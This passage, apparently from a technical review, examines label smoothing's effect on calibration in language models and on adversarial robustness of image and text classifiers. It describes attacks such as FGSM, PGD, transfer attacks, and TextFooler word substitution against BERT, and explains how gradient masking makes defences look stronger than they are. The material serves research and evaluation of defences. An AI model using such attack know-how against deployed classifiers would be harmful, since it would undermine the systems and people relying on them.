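The averages for MMLU-ProX suggest smaller gains, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual languages. For Llama tuned on OpenHermes, the reported average ECE falls only from 0.159 to 0.153, whereas it falls from 0.407 to 0.103 in Arabic and from 0.278 to 0.078 in English.

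### Preference labels and reinforcement learning

After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on pairs of replies, one of which people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with the loss −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m grows as the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's rises above its value in an earlier copy of the model. The loss keeps falling as m grows, as the hard-target loss does for a classifier.

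People sometimes disagree or choose the wrong reply. A variant called cDPO, which *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes, uses the rate of such errors to soften the label. If ε is the probability that a label is wrong, the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln σ(−m)

This is label smoothing with two classes and α = 2ε. The loss is lowest at m = ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is about 2.2 when ε = 0.1. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao proposed a principled alternative to rules of thumb for choosing the smoothing factor.

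Smoothed preference labels limit a model's confidence about which reply people prefer, which is different from its confidence that an answer is correct. In Hanselle and colleagues' test on preference data, smoothing reduced the ECE only slightly, and the models were barely better than guessing. This gives little reason to expect smoothed preference labels to keep a chatbot's factual answers calibrated.

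Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses, so it has no target distribution to smooth. It may therefore undo some of smoothing's earlier effect. In an experiment on reasoning models, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, gave the highest overall accuracy but worse calibration than the base model. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on the same seven tasks with GRPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, its ECE was 0.135, four times as high as with supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning on suitable tasks can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, even with hard targets.

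Reasoning before answering can also distort token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning made these probabilities less well calibrated in most cases. For InternVL3-9B on a set of mathematical problems, reasoning raised the ECE from 0.047 to 0.200, probably because an answer is easy to predict once the model has written out an argument for it. When confidence was instead measured by how often repeated attempts agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons. For reasoning models, agreement between answers may therefore be a better measure of confidence than the token probabilities that label smoothing changes.

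## Does it protect image classifiers from adversarial attack?

Label smoothing gives little or no real protection to image classifiers trained only on ordinary images. Smoothed classifiers can keep high accuracy under simple attacks, which two papers from 2019 presented as a sign of robustness. Stronger attacks have since reduced the accuracy of a heavily smoothed classifier almost to zero. There is no clear evidence that classifiers trained with label smoothing are easier to attack than those trained with hard targets.

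### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. In tests on images, the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most a limit, ε. A common limit is 8/255, which is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate how the loss responds to every colour value. Attacks that use these slopes are called gradient-based. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

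attacked image = image + ε × sign(slope of the loss)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel value by the full limit, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any value that has passed the limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong class's logit higher than the correct one's.

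An attacker who does not know a classifier's weights can train a substitute network, create adversarial images against it, and send those images to the classifier. These transferred attacks often succeed because different networks tend to share weaknesses.

Small changes matter because an image has so many values, 3,072 in the case of CIFAR-10. Suppose each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, the correct logit leads the runner-up by 4.51, and this lead has an average slope of 0.047 with respect to each value. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that reduces the lead is then enough to eliminate it.

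### How a test can mislead

A failed attack does not prove that there are no adversarial examples. In gradient masking, the network's slopes mislead the attack, so the model looks robust although adversarial examples exist. Some test results are typical warning signs:

- An attack with one step does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- Accuracy hardly falls when the limit on the change doubles.
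- A transferred attack does more damage than a white-box attack.

In each case, the attacker with more freedom or information does no better or even does worse, probably because the attack gets stuck.

AutoAttack, published in 2020, is a common way to guard against this. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, another gradient-based attack, and one that does not use gradients. A prediction counts as robust only if none of the four attacks changes it.

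### Logit gaps and slopes

Smoothing keeps the gaps between logits small, and there is a simple way to estimate whether that should help. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treat the logits as straight-line functions of the image. The smallest change that turns the correct class into a given wrong one is then about

ε ≈ (z_correct − z_wrong) / (sum of the absolute slopes of z_correct − z_wrong)

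If smoothing only divided every logit by six, it would divide the top and bottom of this fraction by six, and ε would stay the same. A small logit gap therefore doesn't by itself make a network more or less robust. Smoothing can help only if it reduces the slopes by a larger factor than it reduces the gap.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, does achieve this. Shafahi and colleagues found that it reduces the gap but reduces the slopes much more. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted that 55.0% of images would survive a change of 8/255, and 56.2% survived a one-step attack. The formula is less accurate for MNIST, where the permitted changes are larger.

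Label smoothing did not have the same effect. On MNIST with α = 0.75, it made the slopes smaller but also shrank the gap enough to cancel the benefit, and estimated robustness fell very slightly. Under 40-step attacks with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, networks trained with α = 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95 all had 0% accuracy.

The results changed when Shafahi and colleagues also added random noise to the training images. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 2.9% with noise alone and 71.0% with both noise and smoothing (α = 0.2). They argue that noise extends the effect of smoothing to images that lie slightly outside the ordinary data, as attacked images do. Adversarial training still did much better, at 93.2%.

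On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed to match adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy under 20-step attacks with perturbations of at most 8/255. Logit squeezing uses a logit penalty instead of smoothed labels. The margin loss is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

| Training | No attack | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on margin loss |
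|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (α = 0.95) and noise | 90.7 | 53.9 | 40.7 |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 90.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 |

A network's robustness should be judged by its result under the most damaging attack. By that standard, the smoothed network was less robust than the adversarially trained one, scoring 40.7% against 45.8%. The smoothed network's results under the two attacks also differed by 13 points, which suggests that the cross-entropy attack missed many adversarial examples.

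Logit squeezing held up better at first. Its accuracy fell only to 49.9% when the cross-entropy attack had nine random starts, but a 1,000-step attack on the margin loss reduced it to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the squeezed network is less robust than the adversarially trained one against attacks this strong. They also checked that its accuracy fell to zero when the attack had no effective limit, which rules out a complete failure of the attack but not a partial one.

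### Results that suggested protection

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* reports gains from smoothing without added noise. The table gives its accuracy results, in per cent, for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The smoothed networks use α = 0.1, and the limits for BIM are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST, hard targets | MNIST, smoothed | MNIST, adversarial training | SVHN, hard targets | SVHN, smoothed |
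|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 0.05 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 97.4 | 11.7 | 42.1 |
| BIM, ε = 0.2 | 11.4 | 70.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| BIM, ε = 0.4 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 49.8 | – | – |
| DeepFool | 5.0 | 18.3 | 57.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.6 | 4.6 | 44.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The gains under BIM are large, but they show one of the warning signs. Doubling the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the smoothed MNIST network's accuracy by only 1.1 points. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing. The 68.9% accuracy at 0.4 therefore probably means that BIM got stuck and missed attacks that would have worked.

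The results for the other two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, are harder to interpret. DeepFool repeatedly pushes an image towards the nearest class boundary. The paper sets no explicit limit on how much either attack can change an image. Without a limit, some change will always fool a classifier, so the remaining accuracy mostly reflects how often the attack failed to find one. A better measure of robustness would be the size of the change each attack needed to fool the model. The paper also notes that Carlini–Wagner ran for too few iterations on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, and that more would have broken the models.

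The paper's theoretical example is stronger evidence, because there the best attack is known exactly. It has two classes and a linear classifier, and each feature j has a mean of +μ_j in one class and −μ_j in the other, with variance σ_j². The weights that give the highest accuracy under attack are

w_j ∝ sign(μ_j) × max(0, |μ_j| − ε) / σ_j²

An attacker can cancel any feature whose mean is smaller than ε, so the most robust classifier ignores such features. In simulations with 10 and 100 features, label smoothing moved the weights toward those of this robust classifier. The smoothed classifiers were more accurate under attack than the classifier that is most accurate without attacks, and about as accurate as it on unchanged data.

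The simulations used a variant that gives the share α to the class with the lowest logit. With two classes, this matches ordinary smoothing when the prediction is right. Smoothing can therefore make a classifier truly more robust in principle. But a linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere, so an attack cannot get stuck, and the example is little evidence of whether attacks on deep networks get stuck.

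### Cones in feature space

*Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024) offers an explanation based on the penultimate layer. The region of feature space that a network assigns to a class is roughly a cone with its tip at the origin. This follows from the formula for the logits, because if the biases are small and the classes' weight vectors have similar lengths, the network predicts the class whose weight vector is closest in direction to the features.

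To check this in large networks, they moved the features of correctly classified images towards the origin in 100 equal steps. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the predicted class first changed at step 99.8 on average, so the features stayed in the same region almost all the way.

Smoothing shortens the features and brings them closer to the middle of the cone. The table compares ImageNet networks trained with hard targets and with α = 0.1. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the point in feature space with the lowest loss for its class. The attack was FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

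| Network | Targets | Average feature size | Alignment | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Hard | 0.62 | 0.27 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 0.29 | 0.32 | 61.6 |
| Swin-T | Hard | 1.38 | 0.36 | 83.9 |
| Swin-T | Smoothed | 0.67 | 0.44 | 79.0 |

Park and colleagues argue that shorter features are not necessarily easier to attack. These features are closer to the origin, where all the cones meet, but the same change to an image also moves them less. The direction of the movement matters more, in their view. When features lie near the middle of the cone, the gradient points towards the origin, so the attack pushes them along the cone and they stay in the same class, whereas the gradient for features near the side points across the boundary.

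This explains why FGSM fails more often, but it does not show that the images are safe. If the nearest boundary is at the side of the cone, an attack that moves the features toward the origin moves them in the wrong direction, and one that moves them sideways could still succeed. The network would then have seemed robust only because its gradients gave the first attack a poor direction, which is a form of gradient masking. The test used a single one-step attack, so its results cannot distinguish gradient masking from real protection. Even if the gains are real, they are small, and most attacks on the smoothed networks still succeeded.

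### What stronger attacks found

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) made the most direct test in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing at α = 0.9, the value that gave the highest accuracy under PGD, and compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

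| Attack | Smoothed, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15 | 51.14 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| Auto-PGD | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Output-diversified starts | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

In the initial tests, the smoothed network's accuracy under PGD was 74.83%, compared with 0% for a hard-target network. Stronger attacks showed that this result overstated the smoothed network's robustness. MultiTargeted restarts the attack with a different wrong class as its target, and Auto-PGD, one of the four parts of AutoAttack, adjusts its own step size. The most effective attack restarts 20 times from points chosen to make the network's logits as varied as possible. It left the smoothed network with almost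 no correct predictions, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only two points lower than under PGD.

The simpler tests had already shown two warning signs. First, FGSM and 10-step PGD both did more damage than 20-step PGD. Second, the transferred attack did far more damage than white-box PGD, although it used no information about the smoothed network.

The starting point also mattered for the Carlini–Wagner attack. With a limit on the overall size of the change instead of on each colour value, the smoothed network's accuracy was 37.8% when the search began at the original image and 8.5% when it began at a black image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 43.1% from the original image and 42.1% from a black image.

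Fu and colleagues still think label smoothing is worth trying when a developer needs a quick, low level of defence, but their transfer result weakens that advice. An attacker who trains an ordinary network on similar data can fool the smoothed network on most images without seeing its weights.

The smoothing in this experiment was also much stronger than usual. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others, compared with 0.91 and 0.01 at the usual α = 0.1. In Fu and colleagues' tests, smoothing markedly affected PGD only when α was above 0.3, so a network trained with α = 0.1 may not even look robust.

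### Why PGD gets stuck

Fu and colleagues trace the illusion to the limited gap between logits. The formula for the best gap puts the correct logit 4.51 above each wrong one at α = 0.1 and 0.75 above at α = 0.9. The measured logits were close to this, ranging from about −0.55 to 4.5 at α = 0.1 and from about −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9. With hard targets, they ranged from about −5 to 15.

They illustrate the consequence with an image that has only one value. An attack changes this value in the direction that lowers the correct logit. In a network trained on hard targets, the correct logit soon falls below a wrong one, and the attack succeeds. In a smoothed network, both logits vary within a narrower range, so the points where they cross can be further apart. The attack may then reach the largest change allowed, or a local minimum of the correct logit, before the logits cross. Changing the value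 in the other direction might still make them cross.

But small logits alone cannot be the cause. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, and dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change the sign of any slope of the margin loss. Smoothing must also change how the logits vary around an image.

Another possible cause is the loss that the attack uses. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a colour value x is

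Σ p_k × (slope of z_k − slope of z_correct), over the wrong classes k

Label smoothing spreads the attack over more classes, but this cannot be the main cause either, because PGD on the margin loss, which uses only the strongest wrong class, left the accuracy at 74.1%. An attack on a hard-target network mostly pushes the image towards the runner-up, which usually has most of the probability among the wrong classes. In a network that fits its targets at α = 0.9, all nine wrong classes have a probability of 0.09, so the attack follows an average of nine directions.

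Changing the attack's starting point had the largest effect, which suggests that there are many points around the original image where an attack can get stuck. Fu and colleagues say they do not know why smoothing produces them.

### Ordinary networks under AutoAttack

Simple attacks can overstate robustness, as results from a much larger set of models show. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 public ImageNet models. Its main robustness measure is the share of normal accuracy that a model keeps under attack, combining results from FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack. The average was 0.20 on this measure but only 0.04 under AutoAttack, where nearly all the models without adversarial training scored below 0.1.

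In a comparison of 11 matched pairs, standard networks scored 0.12 under the simple attacks and 0.04 under AutoAttack, while adversarially trained networks scored 0.52 and 0.68. A stronger attack should not give a higher score, so AutoAttack was probably limited to smaller changes to the images. If so, the standard networks' drop is more striking, because smaller changes caused it.

One set of models shows the same pattern that Fu and colleagues saw. A training recipe called A1 combines 600 epochs of training with extensive data augmentation and a loss that treats each class as a separate question. It raised the score from 0.12 to 0.47 under the simple attacks, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues did not test label smoothing separately, so their results cannot show how much it contributes, but they do show that changes in ordinary training can make a network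 look several times as robust with almost no real gain in robustness.

They prefer the simple attacks for their ranking, partly because AutoAttack reduces almost every model to a similar score. Critics of AutoAttack also say that it alters images too visibly. A measure that separates the models is useful for ranking them, but it is less suitable for judging a defence, where the question is whether any adversarial example exists within the limit.

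### Does smoothing make a network weaker?

Even if smoothing doesn't make a network more robust, it doesn't necessarily make it less robust. Showing harm would require testing smoothed and hard-target networks against the same strong attack, with a perturbation limit small enough for both to keep some accuracy. At 8/255, the accuracy of hard-target networks is already close to zero, so smoothing could hardly lower it further.

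The evidence that label smoothing reduces robustness is weak. Shafahi and colleagues estimated a very slight drop on MNIST at α = 0.75, using a linear approximation. Under DeepFool, smoothing lowered accuracy on SVHN from 3.1% to 0.7% but raised it on MNIST from 5.0% to 18.3%, and neither test explicitly limited how much the attack could change the image.

Shafahi and colleagues tested transferred attacks by using adversarial images made on an ordinary network to attack MNIST networks trained with label smoothing. Accuracy fell as smoothing increased, from 29.3% at α = 0.2 to 21.3% at α = 0.75 and 19.8% at α = 0.95. But the tests did not include a hard-target network trained without noise, so they don't show whether smoothing is better or worse than no smoothing.

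Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, provide a rough baseline. They made adversarial examples on a hard-target ResNet-18 and tried them on four other ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. With perturbations limited to 8/255, between 71% and 93% of the attacks succeeded. In Fu and colleagues' test, the transferred attack cut the smoothed network's accuracy from 94.74% to 8.15%, a success rate of about 91%. The smoothed network was about as vulnerable as the more vulnerable of the ordinary ones. The two studies used different networks, so this comparison could miss a moderate gain or loss in robustness.

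### Attacks made on a smoothed network

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know which networks make the best substitutes for an attacker. The table gives the percentage of transferred attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8/255. Each column is a target network, and each figure is an average over three substitutes.

| Substitute's training | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
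|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.1 | 93.0 |
| Weaker smoothing | 47.5 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 61.8 |
| Stronger smoothing | 50.7 | 46.8 | 50.6 | 63.4 |
| Mild adversarial training | 87.8 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 92.2 |

Smoothing made the substitute much less useful for attacking other models. The drop was larger on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack success rate against DenseNet-121 fell from 81.4% with hard targets to 35.5% with weaker smoothing and 23.1% with stronger smoothing.

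They explain transfer by two properties of the substitute. The first is smoothness, or how little the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes, which they measure by the loss's largest curvature with respect to the image. The second is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the substitute's gradient and the target's. They prove a lower bound on the attack's success rate that rises with both. Mild adversarial training makes the loss much smoother and reduces gradient similarity only slightly, which is why attacks transfer better from a slightly robust substitute. Label smoothing also made the loss smoother, but it reduced gradient similarity enough that attacks transferred worse.

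Gradient similarity may not be the whole explanation. The cosine between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network the attacker starts from, yet attacks transferred well from an ordinary network to Fu and colleagues' smoothed one. If a smoothed network's gradients are misleading, they would misdirect attacks made on that network but not attacks made on an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues also used AutoAttack to check that their conclusions did not depend on PGD.

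These results concern the safety of networks other than the smoothed one. If a company publishes a smoothed classifier, it is less useful for attacking the company's other systems than a classifier trained on hard targets would be, but attackers can still train a hard-target substitute themselves.

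## Does it help in adversarial training and in text classifiers?

Mild label smoothing makes adversarially trained image classifiers slightly more robust, usually by less than one percentage point. Heavy smoothing combined with a low-compute form of adversarial training can make a weak network look robust. Smoothed text classifiers resist some attacks better, but the most effective attack still succeeds on most texts.

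### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training repeats three steps for each batch of images:

1. Attack the images, usually with ten steps of PGD, using the network's current weights.
2. Calculate the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels.
3. Change the weights to reduce that loss.

Label smoothing softens the labels in step 2. The attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation, because each update requires ten extra gradient calculations.

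Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that a network classifies correctly. During adversarial training, it often peaks and then falls on new images while it keeps rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with adversarial changes of up to 8/255. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.8% and ended at 42.5%.

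The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites benchmarks in which stopping early gains about as much as almost all earlier, more elaborate methods.

### How much mild smoothing adds

Pang and colleagues also tested label smoothing in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, again with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The margin attack is PGD on the margin loss, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts.

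| α | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, margin attack | WideResNet, no attack | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52 | 48.51 | 50.55 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 82.69 | 48.76 | 50.59 | 85.96 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 82.73 | 49.20 | 50.90 | 86.09 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 82.51 | 49.24 | 50.85 | 85.99 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 82.39 | 48.83 | 50.44 | 86.19 | 52.71 |

Pang and colleagues report that mild smoothing helps by 0.5 to 1 point and warn that too much can reduce robustness. Under AutoAttack, the gains in the table are 0.3 to 0.8 points. Raising α to 0.4 removed about half of the ResNet-18's gain, but the model was still slightly more robust than without smoothing.

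The gain also depends on the attack. It was at most 0.35 points when the attack targeted the margin and 0.5 to 0.7 points when the same attack targeted the cross-entropy. Gradient masking may explain part of this difference, and Pang and colleagues advise careful testing for that reason. But there was still a gain under AutoAttack, the most damaging attack they used.

They do not report the spread of results for the smoothing runs. They trained a related method five times, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so the larger gains are probably not due to chance.

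Other settings affect robust accuracy far more than label smoothing does. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%. In a larger WideResNet with a smoother activation function, label smoothing with α = 0.1 raised this accuracy by only 0.02 points, and α = 0.2 lowered it by 0.25. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that increasing α from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the robust accuracy of a vision transformer by 0.2 points and lowered that of a convolutional network by the same amount. It did not report a comparison with hard targets.

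Pang and colleagues suggest that label smoothing helps by correcting confidence, since adversarially trained networks classify only 80% to 85% of ordinary images correctly. They tested each network at its most robust point in training, so their results do not show whether smoothing prevents robust overfitting.

### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang offer an explanation for both robust overfitting and the benefit of softer labels. Some features belong to one class, while others, such as wheels, belong to several. Wheels raise the "lorry" logit as well as the "car" logit, so with hard targets, a network that relies on them has a slightly higher loss on every picture of a car. This hardly matters early in training, but once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels. That makes it easier to attack, because wheels helped it rule out birds, cats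 and other classes without them.

To measure this, they calculate how much each feature contributes to a class's logit, averaged over attacked test images of that class. They then compute the cosine similarity between the contributions for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. A higher total means the network relies more on shared features.

| Limit on the attack | Total at best epoch | Total at last epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch (%) | Robust accuracy at last epoch (%) |
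|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

The two measures fall together, which fits the explanation but does not prove that losing shared features reduces robustness. The network also memorises training images late in training, which could cause both declines.

The evidence on softer labels comes from distillation. When a network learned partly from a teacher's predictions, its use of shared features and its robust accuracy changed little between the best and last epochs. A teacher can give a picture of a car a higher probability of being a lorry than of being a bird, which directly rewards the network for using features that cars and lorries share, such as wheels. Uniform smoothing instead gives both wrong classes the same target.

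Uniform smoothing appears only in the theory, which uses a linear classifier with three classes. Each class has its own feature, and each pair of classes shares one. With hard targets, the classifier gives the shared features no weight once the attack limit passes a threshold, even though using them would make it more robust. Smoothing raises that threshold and, below it, increases the weight on the shared features. However, all the classes in this model are equally similar to each other, so uniform labels and a teacher's labels are equivalent. Real classes are not equally similar, so the two kinds of label differ, and the theory supports distillation better than it supports ordinary smoothing.

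### When smoothing inflates the result

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, showed that label smoothing can also make tests of an adversarially trained network misleading. They built a deliberately flawed training method that adds random noise of up to six times the attack limit to each image, takes one FGSM step, and then clips the change in every colour value to the limit. If the step is as large as the limit, the noise alone determines about two-thirds of the values, so the network trains mostly on noise.

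Without smoothing, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a robust accuracy of about 0% under 20-step PGD. With a target of 0.25 for the correct class (α ≈ 0.83), its measured robust accuracy rose to about 75%. This resembles the combination of noise and smoothing that Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019.

Naseer and colleagues then attacked such networks using a second network whose gradients are not misleading. Their guided attack pushes the target network's logits away from their original values and towards those of the second network. The table gives accuracy in per cent for WideResNets, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Feature scattering is an earlier defence that uses heavy smoothing, and TRADES is a version of adversarial training that balances ordinary and robust accuracy. In these tests, feature scattering, TRADES and standard adversarial training all used a target of 0.5 for the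 correct class.

| Training with heavy smoothing | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, guided | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step and noise | 72.9 | 29.7 | 39.5 | 1.6 |
| Feature scattering | 68.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 1.1 |
| Standard, ten steps | 46.8 | 44.7 | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| TRADES | 53.1 | 51.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |

The first two methods did best under PGD but worst under the guided attack, while the other two did only slightly worse under the guided attack than under PGD. So when a network has trained against a multi-step attack, smoothing is much less likely to make it seem more robust than it is.

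Naseer and colleagues add that heavy smoothing can reduce real robustness, citing TRADES on CIFAR-10, where robustness fell from 52.8% without smoothing to 51.9% with it. In their other five comparisons, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, the smoothed networks were 0.3 to 0.9 points more robust. The effect is small, as it was in Pang and colleagues' tests.

The problem also affects published defences. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested 17 defences based on adversarial training. For six of them, a new attack reduced robust accuracy to more than two points below the level reached by the best existing single attack. An attack on the margin tries to lower the correct logit and raise a wrong one at the same time. If these aims call for opposite changes to a pixel, the attack follows the aim with the larger gradient, even when that does not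 help it succeed. The new attack avoids this by first pursuing one aim alone. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause of the imbalance between the gradients, but Fu and colleagues object that the paper does not explain how smoothing produces it.

### Attacks on text classifiers

An attacker can target a text classifier by replacing a few words, since words can't be shifted slightly the way an image's pixels can. In one example, changing "excitement" to "exhilaration" made a film review classifier choose the wrong class.

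Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, DistilBERT and ALBERT, with α = 0.45 and tested them against four attacks. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with synonyms. BAE does the same with replacements from a language model. Both use only the classifier's outputs, while SemAttack and a gradient-based attack also use its gradients.

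The table gives the percentage of BERT's correctly classified texts that each attack turned into errors, first with hard targets and then with label smoothing. The four tasks are classifying film reviews (SST-2), classifying news by topic (AG News), classifying restaurant reviews (Yelp) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
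| TextFooler | 96.4 / 88.9 | 88.3 / 77.5 | 99.3 / 92.9 | 96.5 / 96.2 |
| BAE | 57.1 / 53.4 | 74.8 / 62.8 | 55.4 / 45.1 | 75.0 / 74.8 |
| SemAttack | 86.4 / 54.1 | 52.7 / 30.5 | 93.6 / 36.2 | 99.1 / 91.9 |
| Gradient-based | 98.4 / 82.9 | 98.6 / 68.9 | 99.9 / 87.0 | 96.1 / 86.4 |

Smoothing lowered every figure and changed accuracy on unaltered texts by at most half a percentage point. The differences for SNLI under the first two attacks are within the variation between runs. Smoothing didn't help in some other tests. For example, BAE succeeded against ALBERT on SST-2 more often with smoothing (65.0%) than without (60.2%).

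Label smoothing with the usual α of 0.1 gave most of the benefit on AG News, where it cut the TextFooler attack's success rate to 78.4%, but only about a quarter of the benefit on SST-2. Raising α above 0.45 didn't improve robustness further.

The gains usually shrank when a classifier trained on one dataset was tested on another. For BERT trained on film reviews and tested on restaurant reviews, label smoothing reduced TextFooler's success rate only from 99.6% to 98.3%, although it reduced SemAttack's from 95.8% to 68.2%.

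Smoothing also lowered BERT's average confidence in the errors that TextFooler caused on SST-2, from 78% to 64%. Much of this drop follows from the lower targets, though Yang and colleagues see it as a reduction in overconfident mistakes. With two classes, confidence in the predicted class cannot go below 50%, and smoothing at α = 0.45 lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 77.5%. Average confidence in the errors was therefore 57% of the way from 50% to the target without smoothing, and still about 50% of the way with it. These averages do not show whether wrong predictions became easier to tell from right ones.

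### Could smoothing have misled these attacks?

Text attacks can fail for the same reason as image attacks. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided the logits of a trained film-review classifier by very small or very large temperatures. This division does not change any prediction, so it cannot make the classifier more robust. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, in per cent.

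| Confidence | BAE | TextFooler | Word saliency | Character changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Almost 100% | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Almost 50% | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |

These attacks score a replacement by how much it changes the predicted probability, which gives little guidance when every probability is almost the same. At the lowest setting, average confidence was 50.00007%, so differences between texts were close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers.

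Smoothing at α = 0.45 is much milder. Confidence can still vary by more than 20 percentage points, which is ample variation to guide TextFooler and BAE. Even the extreme setting barely affected BAE and added only three points under TextFooler, so low confidence alone is unlikely to explain all of the gains against these two attacks. Overconfidence disrupted the attacks more. If it affected Yang and colleagues' tests at all, it may have made the hard-target models look more robust than they are and the benefit of smoothing look smaller than it is.

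The results for SemAttack are more suspicious. On Yelp, its success rate against the smoothed model was 36%, while TextFooler's was 93%, even though TextFooler has no access to the gradients. The attacks allow different replacements, so the comparison is not exact. Still, TextFooler's success rate shows that most of these texts have adversarial versions, and SemAttack probably missed many of them.

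A more cautious estimate uses only the most damaging attack on each model. By that measure, smoothing lowered the attack success rate by 3 percentage points on SNLI, 7 on Yelp, 9 on SST-2 and 21 on AG News, but the attacks still succeeded on 77% to 96% of texts. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with rescaled logits, a check that Raina and colleagues recommend for any claim of robustness.

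### Soft labels in malware detection

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) uses soft labels to detect malicious Android apps. It represents each app as about 1.5 million yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a particular permission. The attacker may change up to 25, 50 or 100 features and can see the detector's confidence.

Their labels are not uniform. The share α follows the prediction of another model, a random forest:

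target = (1 − α) × hard label + α × random forest's probability of malware

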